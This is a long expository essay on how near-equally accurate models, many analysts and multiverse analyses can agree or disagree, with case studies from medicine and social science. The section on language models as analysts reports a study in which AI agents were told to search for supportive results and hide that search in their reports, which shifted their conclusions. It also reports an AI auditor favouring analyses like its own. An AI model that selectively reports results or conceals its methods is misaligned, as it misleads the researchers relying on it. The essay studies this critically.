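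In census data on income, the main reasons for one tree-based model's predictions were usually marital status, family relationship and occupation, while those for the logistic regression were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might raise a concern about the logistic regression but not the tree-based model, even when both made the same prediction.

Thackshanaramana explains the gap by what each family can represent. In a linear model, the contribution of input j to a prediction is

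contribution = wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

where wⱼ is the input's coefficient and xⱼ is its value for the person in question. The values of the other inputs do not appear, so the contribution of education is the same however much work experience a person has. A tree can give education more weight for experienced workers. If education and experience really do interact in this way, collecting more data will not make the two explanations the same.

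The measured gap probably has other causes too. The logistic regression averaged 79.2% accuracy, compared with 81.8% to 82.7% for the tree-based models, so a tolerance of one percentage point would have excluded it from many of the comparisons. SHAP also used an exact calculation for the trees but a sampled estimate for the logistic regression. When Thackshanaramana repeated the test on five datasets with another explanation method, the gap in average correlation was 0.08 instead of 0.26.

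Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, found more reason to expect agreement in larger samples. For each of five datasets, they picked the three best models from 17 kinds, trained them on samples of increasing size, and compared their SHAP explanations. With fewer than 128 cases, the explanations varied a great deal. As the samples grew, the explanations became more alike on data about heart disease, diabetes and reoffending.

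However, Poiret and colleagues defined the consensus as the average explanation from the same models at the largest sample size, so some movement towards it was built into the test. The models were also similar to each other on two of the three datasets. All three models for reoffending used boosting, and all three for heart disease fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each outcome group. More data can remove chance differences among such similar models without removing the differences between model families that Thackshanaramana describes.

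A fourth dataset, on German credit, shows that models' explanations can agree even when the models predict poorly. None of the three models predicted better than chance on the test data, but their explanations were closer to the consensus with the smallest samples than with medium-sized ones.

### Behaviour on new kinds of data

Models that perform equally well on ordinary test cases can perform differently on new kinds of cases. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) attribute many failures on such cases to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it could produce many models with equal test accuracy and nothing in it favours the one that will work in practice. They trained the same network several times with different random seeds, checked that the copies did equally well on the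 ordinary test set, and then stress-tested them on some other behaviour that matters in use.

In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photographs of the retina. Clinics use different cameras, so such a network has to work with cameras it was not trained on. The researchers started with a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on retinal photographs from the United States and India. They did this ten times, changing only the random starting weights of this second stage. The ordinary test set had 3,712 photographs, and the stress test had 287 from a type of camera missing from the training data.

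D'Amour and colleagues scored each network by the probability that it ranks a random photograph showing the disease above a random one that doesn't. The ten scores varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. Scores vary more by chance on a small test set, but they found that this was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007).

They also compared the calibration of two of the networks, meaning how closely each one's predicted risks matched the share of photographs that showed the disease. The two networks had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types, but their calibration differed markedly on the new type. There, the same predicted risk corresponded to different rates of disease depending on the random seed. A hospital that had tested both networks on its existing cameras would have had no reason to prefer either. The experiment covered ten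 networks and one new camera type, so it shows that such differences can occur but not how often they do.

D'Amour and colleagues found larger effects with ImageNet. They trained 50 copies of a standard network, whose accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, accuracy averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two copies disagreed on 51% of the photographs in a collection that other researchers had gathered in a different way, compared with 25% of ordinary test photographs of the same kinds of object.

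The evidence was weaker for a network that recognises skin conditions. Accuracy seemed to vary more across ten copies of the network for some skin types than it did overall. But chance could explain this for three of the four skin types tested, and the p-value for the fourth was 0.03, which is weak evidence after four tests.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. They then tested whether each version rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. They correlated each version's gender associations with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlations ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 and had little to do with accuracy on the task. All the versions therefore agreed on the direction of the pattern, which matches a real one in employment. But they differed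 widely on its strength, and the task did not require them to use it.

Retraining a network with different random seeds can't reveal every flaw. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they think are cancerous. The marks do help predict the diagnosis in the training data, so the most accurate networks will tend to use them whatever the seed. Ten such networks could agree with each other and all fail on unmarked skin.

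The 2025 medical-imaging study also retrained models with new starting weights, but it looked at individual patients, whereas D'Amour and colleagues had mostly measured average performance. The conflicts it found were on ordinary test images, so the random seed can change the prediction for some patients even when the training data included images from the same type of camera.

### Two readings of the same evidence

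Rudin and colleagues see these many good models mostly as an opportunity, partly because a large Rashomon set probably includes a simple model. Suppose that every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ of it, where distance measures how differently two models behave. We can then choose as many models as possible that are more than 2δ apart and far enough inside the Rashomon set that every model within δ of them also belongs to it. Each chosen model has a simple model within δ, and no two can share one, so the set contains at least as many simple models as chosen ones. A larger set usually has room for more chosen models, and therefore more simple ones.

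The FICO data fit this argument. Rudin and colleagues found models of these data that were both accurate and easy to understand, which the competition's organisers had assumed was impossible. One was a decision tree with seven leaves that took 8.1 seconds to compute. Its accuracy was about 72%, close to that of the neural networks and boosted trees. Another was an additive model with 11 inputs and an accuracy of 72.3%.

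Rudin and colleagues recommend listing all the good models of a simple kind and letting users choose among them. For data on reoffending, an interactive tool displays the 1,365 best small trees. A user who knows the subject can look for a tree that treats groups fairly, or one in which predicted risk never falls as the number of past offences rises, without giving up much accuracy. They don't claim that all these models describe the world correctly.

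This is a strong case for someone who has to build a lending tool, but it is less help to someone who wants to understand why people default. Rudin and colleagues point out that their tree relies entirely on interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another, while their additive model has none. The two are about equally accurate, so neither accuracy nor a preference for the simpler or more convenient model can show whether the inputs interact.

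On the sceptical reading, the data do not contain the answer. D'Amour expects the Rashomon sets of many successful systems to be much larger than any examined so far. In the experiments on underspecification, averages of several models often did better on stress tests than single models, but when the models varied a lot, the average could do worse than the best of them.

The preferences that Rudin and colleagues recommend using to choose a model can also create agreement. Singh and Castillo wanted progress in rehabilitation never to raise a prisoner's score, so they allowed only zero or positive points for each unfavourable fact. All 78 of their scoring systems therefore agree that no unfavourable fact lowers the risk of returning to prison, and would have agreed whatever the prison records contained.

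## Studies in which many analysts examine the same data

In a many-analyst study, organisers give several researchers the same dataset and the same question, then compare their answers. In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues reported on 29 teams that had tested whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they did, and nine did not. The teams' estimates of the odds of a red card for dark-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for light-skinned players.

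Such analyses resemble near-equal models, because each is a defensible way to describe the same data. Researchers have also tested claims from the same literature on new data, a check that the studies of near-equal models lacked. We can therefore ask whether a claim that survives reanalysis is more likely to hold up in a new sample.

A group of analysts only partly resembles a Rashomon set. A model belongs to a Rashomon set because its loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. Analysts choose methods they think suit the question, and nobody checks that those methods predict equally well. Two analysts may even define the outcome differently, which leaves no common loss to compare. Disagreement between analysts is therefore weak evidence that near-equal models would disagree. When analysts do agree, their finding holds across a wider range of choices than a Rashomon set covers,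 including how to clean the data and which cases to leave out.

### One hundred published claims

Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, picked one claim from each of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. At least five researchers reanalysed the original data for each claim. They could read the original paper, but they chose their own methods and had to reach a single conclusion. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% supported the original claim, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

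All the reanalysts supported the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half did for 80. If each reanalysis had independently had the same 74% chance of supporting its claim, all five would have agreed for only about 22 claims, so some claims seem sturdier than others. But five analysts are too few to show that all qualified researchers would agree. If 80% of them would support a claim, five picked at random would all support it about a third of the time. With ten reanalysts per claim, at least one would probably have disagreed on some of the 34 unanimous claims.

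The reanalysts agreed less about the size of the effects. Aczel and colleagues converted the results to Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between two groups in standard deviations. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original value, and 57% came within 0.20.

Nearly half of the claims from experiments had unanimous support, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies. In an experiment, the researchers decide who gets the treatment, so analysts have less need to choose which confounders to adjust for. Experiments also provide better evidence about causes. Agreement could therefore be correlated with truth across studies because good design makes both more likely, even if agreement adds no evidence once we know the design.

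Claims from large samples were no more robust than claims from small ones, and reanalysts who rated their own statistical expertise highly departed from the original results about as often as the others. We would expect this if most of the disagreement comes from open questions about method rather than from noise or incompetence.

The 74% figure is probably higher than it would be for the literature as a whole. The study belonged to SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, which sampled claims from 3,900 papers. SCORE checked 600 papers for available data and found them for only 24%, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). SCORE also tried to reproduce results by repeating the original analysis, and Aczel and colleagues dropped any paper whose results could not be reproduced this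 way, though nine of their 100 papers never went through this check. The reanalysts had also seen how the original authors did the analysis, which may have led them to make similar choices.

### The same claims with new data

SCORE distinguishes three tests of a published claim. Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data with the same analysis. Robustness means getting a similar result from the same data with other reasonable analyses, which is a narrower meaning than the term has in philosophy. Replicability means getting a similar result from new data.

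Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers on new data. They counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. By this standard, 49% of the papers replicated, after adjustment for papers with several claims. Small samples probably don't explain most of the failures, since the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. The replication rate ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions of success, and was highest when the new data were pooled with the original data.

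New data therefore overturned more conclusions than new analyses did, although the two studies covered different sets of claims and judged success differently. Effects also shrank more with new data. In the replications, the median effect, measured as a correlation, fell by more than half, from 0.25 to 0.10. On reanalysis, the median Cohen's d fell by about a fifth, from 0.43 to 0.35.

Chance variation between samples would produce this pattern, because journals prefer significant results. Suppose the true difference between two groups is 0.2 standard deviations, and each study compares 50 people with 50 others. Only samples that show a difference of about 0.4 or more will reach significance, so the published studies will report at least twice the true effect. Five analysts who reanalyze one of those studies all use the same sample, and most reasonable methods will find the exaggerated difference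 in it, whereas new samples would show 0.2 on average.

The most direct evidence would come from claims tested for both robustness and replicability. Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, combined the SCORE results and found that reproducibility, robustness and replicability were only weakly correlated with each other. Their abstract lists the correlations as 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, but doesn't match them to pairs or give a sample size or margin of error for each. From the abstract alone, any of the three could be the correlation between robustness and replicability.

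Even so, we can estimate how much any of them could show. Aczel and colleagues tested one claim from each of 100 studies, so at most 100 claims can have both a robustness score and a replication result, and fewer if nobody tried to replicate some of them. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for 100 claims and, as an illustration, for 30. The last two columns convert each correlation into replication rates, assuming that half of all claims are robust and half replicate.

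| Correlation | Interval with 100 claims | Interval with 30 claims | Robust claims that replicate | Other claims that replicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.47 | −0.07 to 0.60 | 65% | 35% |
| −0.04 | −0.23 to 0.16 | −0.39 to 0.32 | 48% | 52% |
| −0.23 | −0.41 to −0.04 | −0.55 to 0.14 | 38.5% | 61.5% |

If the correlation is 0.30, robustness is a useful sign that a claim will replicate, but not a guarantee. If either of the other two figures is correct, the SCORE data do not support the idea that robust claims replicate more often. With an overlap of about 30 claims, none of the three figures would rule out a modest relationship in either direction.

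The true relationship may also be stronger than the measured one. Five reanalysts give only a rough estimate of a claim's robustness, a single replication can fail by chance, and both kinds of error tend to pull a correlation towards zero. Dropping papers that failed the reproducibility check narrows the range of claims, which can also distort correlations. Abatayo and colleagues warn of this distortion in the link between robustness and reproducibility. For comparison, they found a median correlation of 0.23 between replication results and forecasts of them by people and algorithms.

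Aczel and colleagues suggest that a better way to combine the two tests is to repeat the whole set of analyses on each new sample. Suppose one method supports a claim and another does not. If the same split appears in every replication, the choice of method matters to the claim itself, and theorists should ask why. If a different method supports the claim each time, the original split was probably due to chance.

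### Language models as analysts

Recruiting hundreds of analysts takes years, so researchers have begun to use AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code on their own. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used agents built on four language models from 2025 to run 4,946 analyses of three questions. The first was the question about red cards. The second was whether AI assistance lengthens programming tasks, which the agents studied with data from a randomised trial. The third was whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology, which they studied with American election surveys. Bertran and colleagues told every agent which quantity to estimate, so that agents could not disagree just by measuring different things.

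The agents still disagreed. On the election surveys, their estimates ranged from negative to positive, even among analyses that had passed an audit by another language model. The agents had adjusted for different variables, used different kinds of regression, and calculated uncertainty and combined survey years in different ways.

Bertran and colleagues also gave the agents different instructions, or personas. One persona was sceptical of the hypothesis, one was neutral, and one was convinced that it was true. Two more told the agent to search for analyses that supported the hypothesis, and the more extreme of these also told it not to mention the search in its report. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was higher with this most extreme persona than with the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 points on the programming trial. Changing the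 persona from sceptical to convinced had only a modest effect. The choice of language model also affected the results, especially for the red cards and the programming trial.

The auditor rejected 57% of the analyses by the most determined persona and 21% of those by the sceptical one. These rejections narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts, and its own analyses were rejected least often. Goel and colleagues found that language models tend to overrate answers like their own, so this low rate may partly reflect a shared view of what a good analysis looks like.

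These results make agreement between agents hard to interpret. If instructions can move the share of supporting analyses by 66 percentage points, a large majority may reflect the instructions more than the data. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts with the code and data. They also warn that agents may share blind spots from their training, which would produce agreement even under neutral instructions.

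In another test, they gave agents one human team's written method from the red-card study and let the agents depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's original estimate. This shows that the team's unreported choices mattered little, but not that the method was right, because the agents had started from it.

Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, examined which choices had made the difference. They used language models to extract the decisions from the code of 204 of the red-card analyses, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and of 19 human teams. They then grouped the decisions into "forks", which are questions with mutually exclusive answers, such as what to do about players with no skin-tone rating. They found 317 forks, most of which few analyses ever reached. To find the forks that really divided the analysts, they calculated

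effective options = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of analyses that took option i. An even split between two options gives 2, and a 90–10 split gives about 1.2. Seventeen forks had a value above 1.5 and were reached by at least a quarter of the analyses.

Balaji and colleagues then tried to predict an analysis's result from its choices at 36 forks. In cross-validation, the choices explained about 29% of the variation in whether an analysis supported the hypothesis, but only 8% of the variation in the size of its estimate. The fork that contributed most to the verdict was how to calculate standard errors. These measure the uncertainty of an estimate and leave the estimate itself unchanged, so two analysts can find the same difference in red cards and still reach opposite conclusions. (Nobody assigned the choices at random, so these figures describe associations and not effects.)

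Many choices would have been hard to foresee. Bertran and colleagues sorted the agents' decisions using a fixed list, but a third of the 1,120 decisions they recorded in these analyses did not fit it. Written reports are also incomplete. Balaji and colleagues could recover about 64% of the agents' decisions and about 53% of the human teams' decisions from the reports alone.

### Multiverse analysis

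A single researcher can also explore the alternatives systematically with a multiverse analysis, a method that Sara Steegen and colleagues named in 2016. The researcher lists the reasonable options for each choice, runs every combination and compares the results. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether ageing makes patients more likely to return. It considers two definitions of a return, three ways of handling patients who moved away, four sets of variables to adjust for, and two kinds of regression. That makes 2 × 3 × 4 × 2, or 48 analyses. Researchers often present the results as a specification curve, which orders the estimates from lowest to highest and shows the choices behind each one.

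The case for running a multiverse analysis is that the alternative analyses exist whether or not anyone reports them. *The many worlds of analysis* says that theory is often too vague to single out one regression, yet most studies report only "a few carefully curated estimates". A multiverse makes it harder to present a lucky choice as the only possible one. Multiverses are also becoming easy to produce. Jessica Hullman (2026) notes in the blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?* that an AI agent can already build one from a published paper, and asks how much readers would learn if every paper came with one.

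A multiverse, like a many-analyst study, includes analyses because they are reasonable, whereas a Rashomon set includes models because they are accurate. Some statisticians combine the two ideas. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes work that filters the candidate models by how well they predict.

### The dispute over multiverses

In July 2026, Modrák published a critique of how researchers use multiverse analysis. According to *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on displaying multiverses, Modrák reviewed published examples and found that about a quarter focused on the overall spread of estimates and treated the individual analyses as less relevant. Modrák calls this "manufacturing of doubt". He proposes judging a multiverse by its worst analysis and treating a very large number of analyses as a weakness.

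The hospital example shows why these proposals make sense. Ageing makes people frailer, and frailty makes them more likely to return, so an analysis that adjusts for frailty removes part of the effect the hospital wants to measure. If two of the four sets of variables include frailty, 24 of the 48 analyses measure something different and may well find little effect. The hospital could then report that half of all analyses cast doubt on the finding. A reader who looked only at the spread of results would miss this problem, which is visible in the worst analysis.

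A larger multiverse makes this worse because the method combines the options for each choice with the options for every other choice. Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 analyses. If three of those choices include one indefensible option, only 128 of the analyses are sound, and nobody will read all 1,024 to find them. Size is still only a warning sign, because a large multiverse doesn't have this problem if all its options are defensible.

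Modrák's criticism applies more to disagreement than to agreement. Adding bad analyses to a sound set can create disagreement, but under the containment assumption it can't make unanimity misleading. A percentage can still be misleading, since 95% of 10,000 analyses may agree only because the researcher varied many details that make no difference.

Defenders of multiverse analysis had answered similar complaints before July, and they concede many of the problems. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) use case studies to argue that multiverses make findings in computational social science more robust and transparent, but they also warn against "flooding the zone" with analyses. In *Multicurious*, a guide for researchers, Short and colleagues (2026) recommend checking that every analysis is defensible and equivalent to the others, and they discuss registering the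 plan in advance. On this view, researchers should fix a careless multiverse by choosing its analyses more carefully, because reporting only one analysis would hide the choices again.

Others put much of the blame on how researchers display their results. *IPMAN* agrees that readers should look at individual analyses, and argues that current plots make this difficult. Krähmer and Young (2026), in *Visualizing vastness*, propose a plot that keeps the details of thousands of analyses visible. Better plots would help a reader find the analyses that adjust for frailty, but the reader would still need to know that adjusting for frailty is a mistake.

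*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) addresses that problem by requiring researchers to state which causal assumptions they are willing to defend and to run only the analyses that make sense under them. The paper applies this approach to three well-known multiverses whose findings had seemed fragile. The verdict of fragility held in one case and was reversed in another. In the third, the instability came from analyses that none of the stated assumptions justified. The paper concludes that when results still differ between sets of causal assumptions, only evidence from outside the multiverse can settle the matter.

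Selecting analyses by predictive accuracy would not have achieved this. Frailty helps predict who will return, so models that include it will usually have lower loss than models that leave it out. With a strict enough tolerance, the hospital's Rashomon set would contain only models that adjust for frailty, and age could hardly matter in any of them.

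## Findings that models agreed on and that were checked afterwards

A pattern that accurate models share can be true of the models, the sample, the population or causes in the world. Later evidence sometimes shows how far it holds, as with findings about asthma and pneumonia, COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and gene signatures in breast cancer. Researchers have also reported agreement among many models about a gene linked to HIV and a daily rhythm in anxiety, but those findings have had little or no outside checking.

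These cases show how a pattern shared by models can mislead and what kind of evidence exposes it. They can't show how often agreement between models is right, because the first three are well known for their surprising outcomes, and few people retell cases in which a later study confirmed the shared pattern.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In 1997, Gregory Cooper and colleagues published a comparison of eight kinds of model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Doctors wanted to know which patients were at low enough risk to treat at home. The researchers built the models from the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on 4,352 others. They used each model to select the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival, varying the share selected from 10% to 60%. Across that range, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other, so the eight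 models were near-equal by the usual standard.

One method in the project learned a set of rules, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The team decided against using a neural network on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps other harmful ones that nobody could see.

In 2015, Rich Caruana, who had worked on the earlier project, returned to the pneumonia data with other colleagues and fitted additive models, which are easy to read. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues explained that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

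To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 11% of patients without asthma die. Among patients with asthma, 20% would die with ordinary care but only 6% with intensive care, and 95% receive intensive care. Overall, 6.7% of patients with asthma die, so every accurate model will rate them as being at lower risk than other patients. If a hospital trusted the models and sent patients with asthma home, at least 20% of them might die.

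The pattern was true of the models and the sample, and probably of new patients too, as long as hospitals kept treating asthma in the same way. It was also causal in one sense, because having asthma led to better care, which prevented deaths. But the doctors needed to know what would happen to these patients without intensive care, and for that question the direction of the pattern was wrong. The eight models used only what doctors knew when a patient arrived, so none of them could separate the effect of the illness from the effect of later treatment. Knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma revealed the problem, and another model of the same records could not have revealed it.

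### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee published a study of what such networks had learned. They trained networks of a common design on the kind of data these groups had used, in which X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from one collection and those of other patients from another.

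They measured how often the networks ranked a patient with COVID-19 above one without it. The retinal study by D'Amour and colleagues used the same kind of score, on which guessing would give 50%. The networks scored above 99% on held-out images from the same collections, but below 80% on images from outside hospitals.

The researchers then looked for the parts of an image that affected the prediction. The networks used the lungs, but also the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray and the patient's position. These features differ between hospitals and machines, so they helped to identify which collection an image came from. In the training data, knowing the collection was enough to tell whether the patient had COVID-19.

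Networks trained on a second dataset also did much worse on outside images, even though its two groups of X-rays came from more similar sources, both in the same region of Spain.

The containment assumption fails here because the Rashomon set is limited to the most accurate networks. Suppose the markings identify the source of every image, and a network that uses only the lungs could be right 85% of the time. The best network is then right 100% of the time, and with a tolerance of one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains only networks that are right at least 99% of the time. This excludes the lung-only network, which is the one that would work in a new hospital. Training a thousand more networks and keeping the most accurate would still exclude it.

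The finding was therefore true of the combined dataset but not of patients at any one hospital, where all X-rays carry the same kind of marking whether or not the patient has COVID-19. The asthma pattern lasted longer, since it would have kept predicting deaths correctly until hospitals changed their treatment. As *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* points out, the usual practice of trusting any model with good test accuracy assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. The held-out images came from the same two collections as the training images, so testing on them did not reveal the problem.

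### Gene signatures in breast cancer

In 2002, Laura van 't Veer and colleagues selected 70 genes whose activity in a breast tumour helped predict whether the cancer would spread. Another team later published a set of 76 genes for much the same purpose, but the two sets had only three genes in common.

Liat Ein-Dor and colleagues showed in 2005 that a single dataset could produce this kind of disagreement. They reanalysed van 't Veer's data and ranked the genes by how strongly their activity correlated with survival. They then built predictors from groups of 70 genes further down the list. Several predicted the outcome about as well as the original 70. Many genes correlated with survival at similar strength, and their ranking changed a good deal depending on which patients were included.

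In 2011, David Venet and colleagues compared 47 published signatures with sets of genes picked at random. Of the 47, 28 did not predict outcomes significantly better than random sets of the same size. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes were significantly associated with outcome. A set of genes that other researchers had linked to laughing after a meal was also significantly associated with outcome.

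The random sets worked because the activity of a large share of all genes rises or falls with how fast a tumour's cells are dividing, and fast-growing tumours tend to have worse outcomes. Each gene may be only a faint sign of growth, but averaging many genes cancels much of the noise. If k genes each have a correlation r with growth and are otherwise unrelated, the correlation between their average and growth is

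√( kr² / (1 + (k − 1)r²) )

With r at 0.3, the correlation is 0.3 for one gene, 0.71 for ten and 0.93 for 70. Two sets of 70 genes with no gene in common would then both measure growth almost perfectly, and so they would make similar predictions. (Real genes are less uniform, and some become less active as growth speeds up, so an analyst has to reverse those before averaging.)

Venet and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the effect of cell division from the tumour data. To do this, they used an index built from genes whose activity rises and falls with a known marker of cell division in normal tissue. After the correction, the link with outcome almost disappeared for both the published and the random signatures.

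The gene lists differed but measured a shared signal, which also held up in new patients. The MINDACT trial, which Fatima Cardoso and colleagues reported in 2016, enrolled 6,693 women and used the 70-gene test to help decide who needed chemotherapy. Some women had a high risk by the usual clinical criteria but a low risk by the test, and went without chemotherapy. About 95% of them survived five years without the cancer spreading to distant organs.

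The claim that the 70-gene test predicts outcomes therefore held up for patients as a group. This is not evidence that these particular genes drive the cancer, because a gene can help predict the outcome simply by tracking cell division. Some of the 70 may well be causes, but showing this would require experiments that change their activity.

### A gene linked to HIV

HIV drugs don't cure the infection because they can't remove the virus that lies dormant in some immune cells. Researchers are looking for human genes that help reactivate the virus, so that treatment can expose these cells. Donnelly and colleagues applied their Rashomon importance distribution to this problem.

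Donnelly and colleagues used data on 74,031 HIV-infected cells from two donors. They took the 7,307 cells with high viral activity and an equal number of the others, and kept the 100 measurements that individually best separated the two groups. They then found the good trees in each of 738 bootstrap samples. LINC00486, a little-studied gene, ranked first, with an importance above zero in 78.4% of the good trees on average. They found no earlier research connecting this gene with HIV.

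This was a large majority but far from unanimous. In 96.2% of the bootstrap samples, the range of importance for LINC00486 included zero, so at least one good tree in each of those samples did not depend on the gene. Donnelly and colleagues use the first figure as evidence that the gene is "necessary for good models". Judging by the second figure, the gene seems to be often useful but seldom necessary, at least among small trees.

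In *Integrated Single-cell Multiomic Analysis of HIV Latency Reversal*, Ashokkumar, Mei and colleagues (2024) built 2,258 decision trees to identify the 10% of cells with the most viral activity. LINC00486 was among the three genes that appeared most often in the trees.

The two studies almost certainly used the same cells. Ashokkumar and colleagues held back 18,508 cells, or 20%, for testing. The other 80% would be about 74,032 cells, almost exactly the number in the study by Donnelly and colleagues. Cynthia Rudin and the HIV researcher Edward Browne also co-wrote both papers. The second result shows that the gene's prominence does not depend on one way of summarising the trees, but it adds no new cells or donors.

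There appears to be no published laboratory test of LINC00486 in HIV. Donnelly and colleagues suggest a mechanism based on research in which the gene helped a different virus, Epstein–Barr, by activating a protein complex that also regulates HIV. This is a reason to test the gene in HIV, but it doesn't show that the gene affects HIV.

Ashokkumar and colleagues ran experiments on two other genes, GATA3 and FOXP1, which they chose mainly because the genes' activity correlated with the virus's. GATA3 tended to be more active in cells with more viral RNA, and FOXP1 less active. If these correlations were causal, GATA3 would increase the virus's activity and FOXP1 would reduce it. The researchers used a virus that makes a cell glow when the virus is active, and counted the glowing cells.

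| Experiment | Type of cell | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce GATA3, then give a drug that wakes the virus | Laboratory line of T cells | Glowing cells fell from 36.9% to 30.8% |
| Reduce FOXP1 | Laboratory line of T cells | Glowing cells rose from about 2% to about 8% |
| Increase FOXP1 | Laboratory line of kidney cells | Glowing cells fell from 60% to 51% |
| Remove GATA3 or FOXP1 | T cells from donors | Viral activity fell slightly, and the drug had less effect |

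GATA3 behaved as the correlation suggested in both types of T cell. FOXP1 did so in the laboratory lines, but removing it from the donors' cells reduced viral activity instead of increasing it. The negative correlation had come from the donors' cells and was present in both donors, so even a stable association did not correctly predict the direction of an intervention's effect in the same type of cell. Ashokkumar and colleagues say that more work is needed to explain this.

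These experiments are not evidence for or against LINC00486, but they suggest caution in guessing a gene's effect from its place in a predictive model when no one has manipulated that gene.

Donnelly and colleagues compared their findings with earlier research. Three of their ten most important genes had already been connected with HIV, and they took this as support for the method. One of the three is MALAT1. In related laboratory work, *HSV-2 triggers upregulation of MALAT1 in CD4+ T cells* reports that a herpes virus raises the activity of this gene in T cells and can reactivate dormant HIV. How strongly the three matches support the method depends on how many of the 100 candidate genes had known links to HIV. If 30 did, ten genes picked at random would include three of them on average.

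The drug treatment is also an obvious possible confounder. Ashokkumar and colleagues had treated the cells with either an inactive liquid or one of three drugs meant to reactivate the virus. One of the drugs changed the activity of 1,558 human genes in the first donor's cells. If a drug activates both the virus and a human gene, that gene will help to predict viral activity even if it has no effect on the virus. Ashokkumar and colleagues warn that some of the genes they found may be "bystanders" of this kind. Comparing only cells that had received the same drug would remove this problem. When the researchers did this for simple correlations, they found fewer linked genes, which they attributed to the smaller number and variety of cells.

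The Rashomon importance distribution also assumes that the data include every important variable. In their later paper on missing variables, Donnelly and colleagues found that when the share of a person's accounts with a balance was the only input from the FICO credit data, its importance was clearly above zero across the good models. When they added other inputs, the range of its importance included zero. This check is possible only with recorded variables, and the HIV data may lack others that matter, such as where the virus had inserted itself in a cell's DNA.

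The link between LINC00486 and viral activity therefore holds in most of the good trees and in these cells, but with only two donors it is weak evidence about people in general. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that a larger model trained on one donor's cells also predicted viral activity in the other's, but that model used up to 1,000 measurements, so its success is little evidence about any one gene. It is still unknown whether LINC00486 affects the virus.

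### Anxiety and the time of day

In *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms*, Cavus, Biecek and colleagues (2026) put more weight on agreement between models. They write that a relationship that stays the same across their whole set of models is "strong evidence of a robust biological or psychological trend".

Cavus and colleagues used data from 34,646 adults in Brazil who answered a four-question screening test between March 2020 and June 2024. A university laboratory had recruited the participants through its Instagram and Facebook pages. The test asks how often a person has had symptoms of anxiety and depression in the previous two weeks. The data also included each person's age, sex and education, and the hour and day of the response.

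They drew 100 bootstrap samples and trained a random forest on each. To see how predicted risk depended on the hour, they set everyone's hour to the same value, left the other inputs unchanged and averaged the predictions, then repeated this for each hour. They plotted the average across the 100 forests, with a band covering the middle 95% of the forests' results.

Predicted risk fell with age, at least after midlife, and was higher among people with less education. It was also consistently higher for one sex than the other. The risk of both anxiety and depression peaked between about 1 and 3 in the morning and was somewhat higher at weekends. Cavus and colleagues describe the effects of the hour and the day as new findings.

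The 100 forests are not a Rashomon set in the usual sense, because Cavus and colleagues set no limit on the forests' loss. They argue that resampling avoids an arbitrary cut-off. But without a cut-off, a forest entered the set whether or not it predicted well, and explanations can agree even when models predict no better than chance, as happened with the German credit data.

The forests were also very similar by design. All of them used one algorithm, and each bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the respondents, so any two forests shared about 63% of their respondents. Their agreement makes it unlikely that a few unusual respondents caused the night-time peak, but it doesn't show that a different kind of model would produce it. Cavus and colleagues suggest varying the settings, random seeds and types of model in future work.

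A more serious problem is that people chose when to answer. Someone who fills in a mental-health questionnaire at 2 a.m. may be awake because of anxiety. Suppose 20% of people have symptoms, which never vary with the time of day, and these people are three times as likely as others to respond at 2 a.m. Then about 43% of the responses at that hour will come from people with symptoms, and every forest will show a peak even though no one's symptoms have changed.

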